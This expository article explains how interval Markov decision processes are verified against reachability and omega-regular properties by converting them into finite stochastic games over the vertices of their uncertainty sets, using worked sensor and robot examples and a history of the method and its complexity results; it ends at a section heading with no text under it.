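# Verifying interval Markov decision processes by turning them into stochastic games

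## Interval models, temporal properties and stochastic games

An interval Markov decision process models a system in which a controller chooses an action at each step and chance affects what happens next. The exact probabilities are unknown, but each has a known lower and upper bound. Engineers and computer scientists use these models for systems whose probabilities they have had to estimate, such as robots and communication networks. Verifying a model means computing the lowest or highest probability that the system behaves as required, such as that a robot reaches its charger or keeps returning to it forever. One way to do this is to add a second player, nature, who chooses the uncertain probabilities. The model then becomes a stochastic game, played between two players and chance, and algorithms for such games have existed for decades.

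### Markov decision processes and policies

An ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP, has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. Each state and available action have a probability distribution over the next state. The controller picks an action, the next state is drawn at random from the corresponding distribution, and this repeats forever. The distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. If every state has just one action, the controller has no choice and the model is a Markov chain.

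For example, a battery-powered sensor may have one message to deliver to a gateway. In the state "ready" it can send at low or at high power. Low power delivers the message with probability 0.6, loses it and leaves the sensor ready to try again with probability 0.3, and drains the battery with probability 0.1. High power delivers the message with probability 0.8 and drains the battery with probability 0.2. The states "delivered" and "dead" are final, so each has a single action that leads back to the same state.

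A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the whole history so far to a distribution over actions, from which the controller draws one at random. A policy is positional if it depends only on the current state and never randomises. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives practical reasons for preferring positional policies: they need no record of the past, whereas a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is awkward to explain when the actions are medical treatments.

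Once the policy is fixed, the probability of every finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends these probabilities to a single distribution over infinite runs, so "the probability that a run satisfies the property" has an exact meaning. For the sensor, the property is delivery. If the sensor always sends at low power, the probability *p* of delivery satisfies *p* = 0.6 + 0.3*p*, because losing a message returns the sensor to its starting state. This gives *p* = 6/7, about 0.857. High power gives 0.8, so low power is the better policy.

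Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this for large models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of them, describes the classical task as deciding whether the probability that a property holds is above or below a threshold. Model checkers can also compute the probability itself to a guaranteed precision.

### Probabilities known only as intervals

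The figure of 0.857 depends on three numbers that someone had to obtain. Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, name measurement errors, statistical estimates and mathematical approximations as sources of uncertainty in such numbers. Their example is also a network of wireless sensors, where the exact probability of losing a message is unknown because of radio conditions, moving nodes and bursts of traffic.

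Suppose the sensor's engineers sent 100 test messages at low power, of which 60 arrived, 30 went missing and 10 drained the battery. Standard 95% confidence intervals for the three probabilities are then roughly 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.18. (The confidence that all three hold at once is lower, though at least 85%, and any result computed from them inherits that figure.)

Intervals also arise when an analyst makes a model smaller. If one state leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and a similar state does so with probability 0.45, the analyst can merge them and give the merged state the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, describe the same approach for systems with continuous states. The analyst divides the state space into finitely many regions and bounds the probability of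 passing from one region to another under each control input.

An interval MDP, then, has the states and actions of an MDP, but for each state, action and possible next state it gives a lower and an upper bound in place of a probability. A distribution over next states is consistent if it respects all the bounds for that state and action. The definition adds one condition, for every state *s* and available action *a*:

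sum of the lower bounds ≤ 1 ≤ sum of the upper bounds.

This condition guarantees that a consistent distribution exists. With every probability at its lower bound, the total is at most 1, and raising the probabilities one after another towards their upper bounds brings the total to 1 at some point. For the sensor's low-power intervals, the lower bounds add up to 0.75 and the upper bounds to 1.28, so the condition holds. Not every combination of values within the intervals is a distribution, however. For example, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05 all lie within their intervals but add up to 1.15.

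The uncertainty set of a state and action is the set of consistent distributions for that pair. Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský (2019), in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, draw it as a slice through a box. The intervals define the sides of the box, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 defines the plane that cuts it. The slice is a polytope, a convex body with flat sides. For the sensor's three outcomes, it is a polygon.

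### What the intervals leave open

Hashemi and colleagues split each step of an interval MDP into three parts. The controller picks an action, nature picks a distribution consistent with the interval bounds, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. The bounds don't specify nature's objective or how often it may change its choice.

Whether nature helps or opposes the controller can change which action is best. Suppose the outcome probabilities are known exactly for high power and uncertain only for low power. If the low-power distribution is 0.5 delivered, 0.32 ready and 0.18 dead, always sending at low power succeeds with probability 0.5/0.68, about 0.735, and high power is better. If the distribution is 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, low power succeeds with probability 0.7/0.75, about 0.933. The worst-case probability of a property is the highest probability that the controller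 can guarantee against a hostile nature, which is 0.8 for the sensor. The best-case probability is the highest that the controller and nature can reach together, which is 0.933 here.

A safety guarantee requires analysing the worst case. The best case suits what Weininger and colleagues call a "design challenge", in which the intervals are tolerances and the engineer can choose any values within them. Hashemi and colleagues describe a setting with the roles reversed, where the actions represent the unpredictable order in which parallel processes run and the designer looks for probabilities that work for every order.

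The other open point is whether nature chooses the probabilities once, at the start, or again at every step. Which reading fits depends on where the intervals come from. A confidence interval estimates one true probability, which stays the same however often the sensor sends, so a single choice is the natural reading. For a merged state, a new choice at every step fits better, because one visit may stand for the first of the original states and the next visit for the second. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call these readings static and dynamic uncertainty in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

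### Names and origins

Researchers use the names "bounded-parameter MDP" (BMDP) and "interval MDP" (IMDP) inconsistently. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 2000) introduced the BMDP as the set of all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities and rewards fit the given bounds. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) kept that meaning and distinguished BMDPs from models in which an adversary picks a distribution at every step. Weininger and colleagues also use BMDP for the model with a controller, but they use IMDP for a model without one, in which nature's choices at each step are the only decisions. Hashemi and colleagues and Suilen and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms.

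Terms treated as synonyms can have different definitions. Suilen and colleagues require every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero, a restriction that Bahmani and colleagues call "stable", but both they and Weininger and colleagues allow intervals that start at zero. It is convenient to use the broader definition, in which an interval MDP has a controller and may have lower bounds of zero, and an interval Markov chain is the special case with one action per state.

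The idea predates all of these names. In operations research, Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, already treated the problem as a game. They adapted policy iteration, which alternately evaluates a policy and improves it, to a hostile and to a helpful choice of probabilities, for rewards that count less the later they come. In computer science, Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, wanted to specify such things as the reliability of distributed systems, rather than to control a process. They labelled each transition with a set of allowed probabilities. In one of their interpretations, a specification describes a set of processes, and a second specification refines it if the second's set lies inside the first specification's set.

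Givan, Leach and Dean brought the interval model into artificial intelligence, with algorithms that give each state an interval of values instead of a single value. Two later lines of work treated the worst case more generally. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, and showed that for suitable uncertainty sets a robust policy takes almost no extra computation. In *Robust dynamic programming*, a report whose journal version followed in 2005, Iyengar (2002) identified the assumption on which the method depends and called it rectangularity, meaning that nature's choice at one state and action must not restrict its choices anywhere else or later on. Iyengar also complained that an earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui used the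 central equation without proving that any policy attains the value it gives. Interval MDPs have separate bounds for each state and action, so they are rectangular unless nature has to choose once and for all. The general model, with uncertainty sets of any shape, is called the robust MDP.

### Properties of infinite runs

Delivery of a message is a reachability property, meaning that the run must enter a target state at some point. Many requirements on systems that never stop are different, such as that a robot visits its charger infinitely often or that every request eventually gets an answer. These requirements can be stated precisely by labelling each state of the model with a letter, so that each run produces an infinite word. A property is then a set of infinite words, and it is omega-regular if a finite automaton can recognise that set. Every property expressible in linear temporal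 logic (LTL), a standard specification language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", is omega-regular.

The automata used here are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the next letter determine the next state. Because an infinite word has no last letter, acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often, not on where it stops. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (*F*, *I*) of sets of states. The automaton accepts a word if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in *F* only finitely often and some state in *I* infinitely often.

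Weininger and colleagues illustrate this with the property "eventually only *y* or eventually only *z*". This could describe a sensor that transmits forever on two radio channels, *y* and *z*, and must settle on one of them. The automaton needs only two states, Y and Z, which it enters on reading *y* and *z* respectively. The pair with *F* = {Z} and *I* = {Y} accepts the words that settle on *y*, and the pair with *F* = {Y} and *I* = {Z} accepts those that settle on *z*. A word that keeps switching between *y* and *z* visits both states infinitely often, so neither pair accepts it.

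A parity condition replaces the pairs with a single number for each state, its colour. In the convention of Bahmani and colleagues, the automaton accepts if the highest colour it visits infinitely often is even. No such condition works on the two states Y and Z. Both need even colours so that the automaton accepts words that settle on *y* and words that settle on *z*, but then it would also accept endless switching. Splitting Z into two states fixes this. The automaton enters Z₁, which has colour 3, when the word changes from *y* to *z*, and moves to Z₂, which has colour 2, if another *z* follows. Y also has colour 2. Endless switching now visits colour 3 infinitely often, so the automaton rejects it.

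So using parity here requires an extra state but gives a simpler condition. Converting in the other direction requires no extra states, because any parity condition is also a Rabin condition: for each even colour *c*, take the states of colour *c* as *I* and all states of higher colour as *F*. Every omega-regular property has a deterministic parity automaton, though papers differ in how they define the parity condition. *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2009), for instance, uses the lowest colour instead of the highest, so colours do not carry over unchanged from one paper to another.

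### The product, and where runs end up

To check a property, one runs the model and the automaton side by side. The states of their product are pairs (*s*, *q*) of a model state and an automaton state. An action leads from (*s*, *q*) to (*s*′, *q*′) with the same probability as it leads from *s* to *s*′ in the model, where *q*′ is the state the automaton enters from *q* on reading the label of *s*. The automaton adds no randomness, so the probability bounds of an interval MDP carry over unchanged. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every behaviour of nature, the probability of an accepting run in the product equals the probability that the original model produces a word with the property. The product of a 1,000-state model and a three-state automaton has at most 3,000 states.

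The controller can also use the automaton's state as memory. Suppose the sensor must use both channels infinitely often and chooses between them each time it is ready. A positional policy on the model fails because it makes the same choice every time. In the product, the automaton's state can record which channel is due next, so a positional policy that follows it succeeds. Weininger and colleagues warn that a policy that needs no memory on the product may need some on the original model.

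End components describe the long-run behaviour of an MDP. An end component is a set of states together with a set of actions such that those actions never lead out of the set, and the controller can use them to get from any of its states to any other. In the one-message example, "delivered" and "dead" each form an end component with their single action. "Ready" belongs to none, since either way of sending may lead out of it permanently. In a finite MDP, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Computing the highest probability of an omega-regular property therefore reduces to a reachability problem on the product. One finds the end components in which the controller can meet the acceptance condition (for a Rabin pair, those that avoid *F* and contain a state of *I*) and maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

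Intervals can break this method, as Weininger and colleagues point out, because the end components may depend on the probabilities nature chooses. If the low-power bounds allowed probability 0 for both "delivered" and "dead" and 1 for "ready", nature could keep the sensor in "ready" for ever, creating a new end component.

### Turn-based stochastic games

A turn-based stochastic game can be pictured as a token moving along arrows between the squares of a board. Each square belongs to the maximiser, the minimiser or chance. On a player's square, that player chooses which outgoing arrow the token follows; on a chance square, a random draw with fixed probabilities decides. Play never ends, so the token traces an infinite path. The maximiser tries to make this path satisfy the property, and the minimiser tries to prevent that. If the squares are coloured and the property is a parity condition,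 the game is a stochastic parity game.

An MDP is a stochastic game with only one player. If the minimiser fixes a policy, the maximiser faces an ordinary MDP. Once the maximiser also fixes a policy, the game becomes a Markov chain, in which the property has a definite probability. The value of the game is the highest probability that the maximiser can guarantee whatever the minimiser does.

In an interval MDP, the controller, nature and chance already move in turn. It is not yet a game of this kind because a player in such a game chooses from finitely many arrows, whereas nature, even for a single low-power transmission, chooses from infinitely many distributions, which form a polygon.

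## A robot with two routes: building the game

A delivery robot at a junction, state *s*, has to reach its goal without falling into a trap. It can take a short route or a long one. The short route leads to the goal with probability between 0.6 and 0.95 and to the trap with probability between 0.05 and 0.4. The long route leads to the goal with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, to the trap with probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and back to *s*, where the robot chooses again, with probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The goal and the trap are final states.

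Nature can do just as well by choosing only among the vertices, the corners of the uncertainty set, as by choosing any distribution in the set. The short route has two vertices and the long route has six, so the model becomes a finite stochastic game small enough to solve by hand.

### Finding the vertices

A vertex is a consistent distribution that is not an average of two different consistent distributions. With interval bounds, a consistent distribution is a vertex exactly when at most one of its probabilities lies strictly between its lower and upper bounds.

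To see why, suppose two of the probabilities lie strictly inside their intervals. Nature could then shift a small amount from the first to the second, or the same amount from the second to the first. Both resulting distributions are consistent, and the original is halfway between them, so it is not a vertex. Now suppose all probabilities but one are at a bound, and the distribution is the average of two consistent ones. A probability at its lower or upper bound can be the average of two permitted values only if both equal that bound. The two distributions therefore agree on every outcome but one. Since each adds up to 1, they agree on that outcome too, so they are identical and the original distribution is a vertex.

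Weininger and colleagues call the vertices "basic feasible solutions", the term for corners in linear programming. We can also use the test to list them. We leave one outcome's probability free, try every combination of lower and upper bounds for the others, and set the free probability so that the total is 1. We keep the result if the free probability lies within its interval.

On the short route, setting the goal to 0.6 forces the trap to 0.4, and setting the goal to 0.95 forces the trap to 0.05. Starting from the trap's bounds gives the same two vertices. On the long route there are three ways to choose the free outcome and four ways to set the other two, so there are twelve candidates. With the goal at 0.5 and the trap at 0.2, the probability of returning is 0.3, which is allowed. With the goal at 0.5 and the trap at 0.05, it would have to be 0.45, which is above the upper bound of 0.4.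 Six of the twelve candidates pass:

| Goal | Trap | Back to *s* | Chance of ever reaching the goal by the long route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 |

The last column applies when the robot always takes the long route and nature picks the same vertex every time. If *g*, *t* and *r* are the probabilities of goal, trap and return, the chance *p* of ever reaching the goal satisfies *p* = *g* + *rp*, which gives *p* = *g*/(*g* + *t*).

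Six vertices for three outcomes is harmless, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

### The board

Weininger and colleagues build the game by adding one new state for every pair of a state and an available action. The robot's model has four such pairs: *s* with the short route, *s* with the long route, and the goal and the trap, each with its only action, staying put. The controller owns the original states and nature owns the new ones.

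When the controller picks the long route in *s*, the game moves with certainty to the state (*s*, long). Nature then chooses one of the six vertices, and the next state is a random draw from that vertex. Nature has two moves in (*s*, short) and one in each of the states added for the goal and the trap, which leads back to the goal or the trap respectively. The game therefore has seven states, and nature has ten moves in total.

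Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) call this the vertex game in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, but draw it with a separate chance square for every vertex. In their version, the robot's board has 3 controller squares, 4 nature squares and 10 chance squares. The game is the same whether the random draw belongs to nature's move or to the square after it.

The added squares must not affect whether a run satisfies the property. For the robot, the goal can have colour 2, and *s* and the trap colour 1, so the highest colour that recurs forever is even exactly when the run reaches the goal. Asadi and colleagues give all added squares colour 0, the lowest. Bahmani and colleagues instead repeat the colour of the controller's square from which the move started. Neither choice changes the highest recurring colour. With a Rabin condition, the sets *F* and *I* exclude the added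 states.

If a property needs an automaton, verifying it also requires the product of the model and the automaton. Bahmani and colleagues build the product and the game together. A controller's square records the model state and the automaton state, a nature square also records the action, and a chance square also records the vertex. The automaton state doesn't affect the probability bounds, so the vertices for each model state and action need to be listed only once, however many automaton states there are.

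### Two values, two different routes

Against a hostile nature, the short route succeeds with probability 0.6. On the long route, nature's most damaging vertex is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which gives the robot a 5/7 probability of success. The vertex (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) gives the same probability of reaching the goal on the current attempt, but it sends more of the failures back to *s* and fewer into the trap. Nature's best choice therefore depends on what happens after a return to *s*, not just on the next step.

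The long route guarantees the robot a probability of at least 5/7 of reaching the goal, even if nature changes its choice from one attempt to the next. On every attempt *g* is at least 0.5 and *t* is at most 0.2, so an attempt that doesn't return the robot to *s* ends in the goal with probability at least 0.5/0.7 = 5/7. Each attempt ends in the goal or the trap with probability at least 0.6, so the robot keeps returning forever with probability 0.

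The controller can't guarantee more by mixing the routes either. Suppose nature always answers the short route with (0.6, 0.4) and the long route with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The robot then reaches the goal with probability 0.6 if it leaves *s* for good by the short route, and 5/7 if it leaves by the long route. No combination of the two does better than the long route alone, so the worst-case probability is 5/7.

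If nature cooperates, the short route gives a probability of 0.95 and the long route at most 16/17, about 0.941, so the best-case probability is 0.95. An engineer who cannot choose the probabilities should be wary of that answer, because the short route guarantees only 0.6. The long route raises the guarantee by more than 0.11 and lowers the best-case probability by less than 0.01.

### Changing who owns nature's squares

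Both values come from the same game graph. For the worst case, the maximiser owns the controller's states and the minimiser owns nature's. For the best case, the maximiser owns all the states. With only one player, the game is an ordinary MDP, so Weininger and colleagues solve it with standard model-checking methods. The resulting policy specifies the robot's routes and the probabilities an engineer should build into the system.

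The controller may also be the one to minimise, which gives four combinations:

| Controller | Nature | Route | Nature's choice on that route | Probability of reaching the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maximises | minimises | long | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 |
| maximises | maximises | short | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.95 |
| minimises | maximises | long | (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 |
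| minimises | minimises | short | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 |

A minimising controller makes sense when the actions stand for something the engineer does not control. The third row fits the setting of Hashemi and colleagues, where a designer picks the probabilities. A suitable choice ensures success with probability 16/17 whichever actions occur. The fourth row applies when nobody controls the actions or the probabilities. Every behaviour of this model reaches the goal with probability at least 0.6.

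Weininger and colleagues treat only controllers that maximise, because negating the property turns a minimising controller into a maximising one. A parity condition is negated by raising every colour by one. Keeping the probability of reaching the goal at or below 16/17 is the same as guaranteeing that the probability of never reaching it is at least 1/17.

In an interval Markov chain, where nature is the only player, the lowest probability of a property is 1 minus the highest probability of its negation, so a method for computing highest probabilities is enough for both. Weininger and colleagues warn that this shortcut fails once there is a controller. In the robot example, the highest probability of never reaching the goal is 0.4, when the controller and nature work together and the robot takes the short route. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.6 instead of the correct worst-case probability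 of 5/7, because the calculation assumes that the controller, like nature, tries to keep the robot from the goal.

If the original model already has two players and its probabilities are intervals, the same construction works without a third player. Weininger and colleagues give the new states to one of the existing players, depending on whether nature should help or hinder. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) also mention a nature that chooses at random. There is then no second player. For instance, if nature picked each of the short route's two vertices half of the time, the short route would be an ordinary action that reaches the goal with probability 0.775.

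### Why the game gives the right values

Theorem 1 of Weininger and colleagues states that for every interval MDP there is a stochastic game with the same two values. Write π₁ for a policy of the controller in the game, π₂ for a policy of nature in the game, and P(π₁, π₂) for the probability that the run satisfies the property. Then

best-case probability = sup over π₁ of sup over π₂ of P(π₁, π₂),

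worst-case probability = sup over π₁ of inf over π₂ of P(π₁, π₂).

Here "sup" and "inf" mean the highest and lowest values that the policies can reach or approach.

The main step of the proof is that choosing vertices at random gives nature exactly the consistent distributions, no more and no fewer. It gives no more because an average of numbers within an interval stays within the interval, and an average of distributions still adds up to 1. To see that it gives no fewer, take the distribution (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) on the long route. None of its three probabilities is at a bound. Keep the trap at 0.15 and shift probability between the goal and the return until something hits a bound. In one direction this leads to (0.5, 0.15, 0.35), in the other to (0.75, 0.15, 0.1), and the original distribution is 60% of the first plus 40% of the second. Splitting each of these again, now between the two outcomes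 that are still free, gives four vertices:

(0.6, 0.15, 0.25) = 0.3 × (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

Each split puts at least one more probability at a bound, so the splitting ends at vertices for any interval bounds. Asadi and colleagues use the general form of this fact, which holds for every polytope. They remark that this is the only place their proof needs the uncertainty sets to have flat sides.

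Policies for the interval MDP carry over to the game. The controller plays as before and ignores which vertices nature has picked. Where nature would choose a distribution *p* in the interval MDP, in the game it picks a vertex at random, with probabilities that make the vertices average to *p*. Each possible next state then has the same probability in both models. Multiplying these probabilities shows that every finite stretch of a run also has the same probability in both, if we ignore the game's added states. The distribution over infinite runs is therefore the same, and since the added states don't affect the property, the property has the same probability in both models.

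Going from the game back to the interval MDP is less direct. In the game, the controller sees which vertex nature picked and may react to it later, but in the interval MDP it sees only states and actions. Positional policies avoid this problem. A positional policy for the controller assigns one action to each state, and one for nature assigns one vertex to each state and action, so both work unchanged in the interval MDP.

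Let *v* be the value of the game when nature is hostile, and suppose both players have optimal positional policies there. If some behaviour of nature in the interval MDP held the controller's optimal policy below *v*, nature could carry that behaviour over to the game and hold the same policy below *v* there, which is impossible. Similarly, if some controller policy got more than *v* against nature's optimal policy in the interval MDP, it would also do so in the game, which is impossible. The worst-case probability is therefore *v*. Bahmani and colleagues use this argument for parity conditions. The best-case probability equals the value of the game with cooperating players if anything the two players can achieve together in the interval MDP they can also achieve in the game, and the game's optimal positional policies are available in the interval MDP.

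In this argument, nature chooses the probabilities afresh at every step, but Weininger and colleagues define the two values with a nature that fixes them all at the start. The worst-case value is still *v*, because the controller's optimal policy does at least as well when nature has fewer options, and nature's optimal positional policy already amounts to a fixed choice. Their proof is only a few lines long and cites an earlier proof for interval Markov chains for the details.

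### The order of moves

Nature moves second in every round. Bahmani and colleagues define nature as a function of the path so far and the chosen action, and Asadi and colleagues likewise let it observe the action first. Moving second gives nature no advantage in an interval MDP, because every action has its own bounds and nature can therefore choose its response to each action in advance. If nature announced at the outset that it would respond to the short route with (0.6, 0.4) and the long route with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the robot would still do best to take the long route, and would still succeed with probability 5/7. For parity conditions, Asadi and colleagues prove in general that the probability the controller's optimal policy guarantees equals the upper limit that nature's optimal policy imposes.

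The order does matter if the probabilities of different actions are linked. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions, *a* and *b*, in which one number between 0.1 and 0.9 sets the outcome probabilities of both. High values are bad for the controller after *a*, and low values are bad after *b*. If nature sees the action first, it can hold the expected reward to 55. If it must choose without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75. They note that a game for this second case needs hidden information or simultaneous moves, so the turn-based game used here doesn't fit.

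### Why neither player needs memory or chance

The proof relied on both players having optimal positional policies in the game. They do in the robot example, because whenever the robot returns to *s*, earlier attempts don't affect what it or nature can still achieve. A choice that is optimal on one visit is therefore optimal on all of them. Randomising doesn't help either. On the long route, nature minimises *g* + *rv*, where *v* is the value of being in *s*. If nature randomises over the six vertices, it gets an average of their six values, which can't be smaller than the smallest.

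This is also why one can solve the robot's game by checking a short list of policies. The controller has two positional policies, and nature has twelve, one for each combination of a short-route vertex and a long-route vertex.

Parity conditions are harder because they depend on what recurs forever, not on any single visit. Bahmani and colleagues cite two proofs from 2004, one by de Alfaro and Majumdar and one by Zielonka, that both players in a finite stochastic parity game have optimal positional policies. Asadi and colleagues extend this result to all robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are polytopes. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) observes that many authors assume from the outset that nature is positional. For parity conditions on interval MDPs, this assumption loses no generality.

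In the vertex game, positional policies are enough for the controller under any Rabin condition but not always for the opponent, although Weininger and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that they are enough for both players. *A Theory of Hanoi Omega-Automata and Games* (2026) recalls that in a Rabin game the player who wants the condition to hold can win without memory if it can win at all, while the opponent may need memory.

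For example, suppose a sensor returns to an idle state after each transmission, and nature decides whether the next one uses channel *y* or channel *z*, with both probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. The property is again that the sensor eventually settles on one channel. It has one Rabin pair for each channel, here defined directly on the model's states. The two vertices are the distributions that give probability 1 to *y* and probability 1 to *z*. A positional nature picks the same vertex every time, so the property holds with probability 1. But if nature remembers the last channel, it can alternate between the two, and then the property never holds.

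In this example, nature could also defeat the property with probability 1 by tossing a fair coin every time. This fixed distribution is optimal for nature, but it is not a vertex, so a positional policy in the vertex game cannot produce it. If a parity automaton is used for the same property, its state records the last channel, so nature can alternate with a positional policy in the product. The robot example avoids this problem because reaching a goal is a simple parity condition.

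### Who stated the link and who proved it

Many papers after Satia and Lave's mention the connection. According to Suilen and colleagues, the most explicit accounts are by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both describe a turn-based game with added states for nature. The games apply to problems that run for a fixed number of steps or in which later rewards count less. Nature can choose from the whole uncertainty set, which is usually infinite.

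Weininger and colleagues published their finite game for interval MDPs and omega-regular properties in 2019. In *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023), Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues wrote that earlier work had mentioned the link between robust MDPs and stochastic games only informally, and that they knew of no formal reduction. That is fair for rewards, but it overlooks the 2019 theorem. Chatterjee and colleagues do go further than that theorem by covering uncertainty sets that are polytopes of any shape and by writing out how policies in the model correspond to policies in the game, including a one-to-one match between positional policies. Their results are for long-run average reward and discounted reward. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille were exploring the same connection for long-run average reward at the time.

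Meggendorfer and colleagues then extended the reduction to total reward and to uncertainty sets of any shape, which may give the game infinitely many moves. Asadi and colleagues gave the fullest proof for parity conditions in August 2026. They follow Chatterjee and colleagues' construction and replace the rewards with colours.

Bahmani and colleagues point out that a stochastic game can also be encoded as an interval MDP. Each of the minimiser's squares becomes a state with a single action, and every arrow leaving it gets the interval from 0 to 1. The vertices are then the distributions that put probability 1 on one arrow, so nature has exactly the minimiser's choices. Any general method for solving interval MDPs can therefore also solve stochastic games. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) establishes the equivalence in both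 directions for robust MDPs with omega-regular properties, and also for models in which the players cannot fully observe the state.

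## Interval Markov chains: probabilities that are fixed, changing or linked

If a sensor can send only at low power, its controller has no choices to make. Its model is then an interval Markov chain in which each attempt delivers the message with probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Nature is the only player, so the vertex game becomes an ordinary MDP whose actions are the six vertices of the sensor's uncertainty set. Solving this MDP gives the same extremes for low power as before, about 0.735 and 0.933.

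Neither number changes if nature picks a new distribution for each transmission instead of keeping one throughout. For some other properties, however, the highest probability is 0 if nature must keep to one choice and 1 if it may change.

### Two readings of the same chain

Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, named the two readings. They call the model an "uncertain Markov chain" if nature fixes the probabilities at the start, and an "Interval Markov Decision Process" if nature may choose them again before every step, based on the whole path so far. The second model has no controller, despite its name. They trace the fixed reading to Jonsson and Larsen and the changing one to Kozine and Utkin, who computed the possible distributions over states after a given number of steps.

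Both readings can fit the same kind of system. In their example, a system communicates over a medium that may lose messages. The probability of a loss may depend only on which medium the builders chose, or it may vary over time with events that the modellers did not fully understand.

Sen and colleagues checked such chains against formulas of PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which can combine or nest statements about states, such as "from here, the probability of delivery is at least 0.9". The two readings can give different answers once a formula contains two statements about probabilities. For example, every fixed chain satisfies the formula "the next attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.6, or it succeeds with probability at most 0.6". Under the changing reading, each of the two statements has to hold for every behaviour of nature. The first fails because nature could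 choose 0.5, and the second fails because it could choose 0.7, so the whole formula fails.

This makes the changing reading look odd, but it is much easier to compute with.

### What it costs to keep the probabilities fixed

The equation for the sensor's chance of delivery, *p* = *g* + *rp*, is linear if the probabilities *g* of delivery and *r* of another attempt are known, but if they are unknown, *rp* is a product of two unknowns. Checking a PCTL formula on a fixed but unknown chain therefore means deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals. Algorithms for it need only polynomial memory, which puts it in the class PSPACE, but they may take exponential time.

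Sen and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) encodes logical formulas in a small chain. For a formula with *m* true-or-false variables, the initial state has one successor for each variable, with a probability between 1/*m*³ and 1/*m*, and another successor that takes the remaining probability. A variable counts as true if the probability of its successor is above 1/(2*m*). Each fixed chain then encodes one row of a truth table, and together the chains cover every row. Checking that a PCTL formula holds in all the chains is therefore equivalent to checking that a logical formula is true in every row, which is a standard coNP-hard problem.

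Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013) showed in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* that checking PCTL on a fixed chain is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. This is because a PCTL formula can require three unknown transition probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* to satisfy *ab* = *bc* = *ca* = *x*/*q*², which forces each of them to equal √*x*/*q*. The comparison is difficult because the two sides may be extremely close, and whether it is in NP had been an open question since 1976.

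For the changing reading, Sen and colleagues reduced the problem to an MDP with the vertices as actions. A chain with *n* states can have on the order of *n* × 2^(*n*−1) vertices per state, so the MDP may be exponentially large, but they showed that polynomial memory is enough. Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger improved the bound to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. The certificate in this case is a policy for nature that, in each state, randomises evenly over at most *n* vertices. Their result covers ω-PCTL, a logic they introduced that can also express requirements such as visiting a state infinitely often.

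Chen and colleagues then found a polynomial-time algorithm. The lowest probability of reaching a target is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, which here has one constraint for each vertex. The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program without listing the constraints if it can quickly find one that a proposed solution violates. For given values of the states, that constraint comes from the vertex that makes reaching the target least likely, which can be found with a small linear program. Reachability and PCTL can therefore be checked in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues remark that ω-PCTL can be too, which supersedes the coNP bound.

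The hardness of the fixed reading also led to approximate methods. *Using Stochastic Comparison for Efficient Model Checking of Uncertain Markov Chains* proposes linear-time bounds for very large chains and an efficient PCTL procedure that may leave some questions undecided.

### Dutreix and Coogan's algorithm

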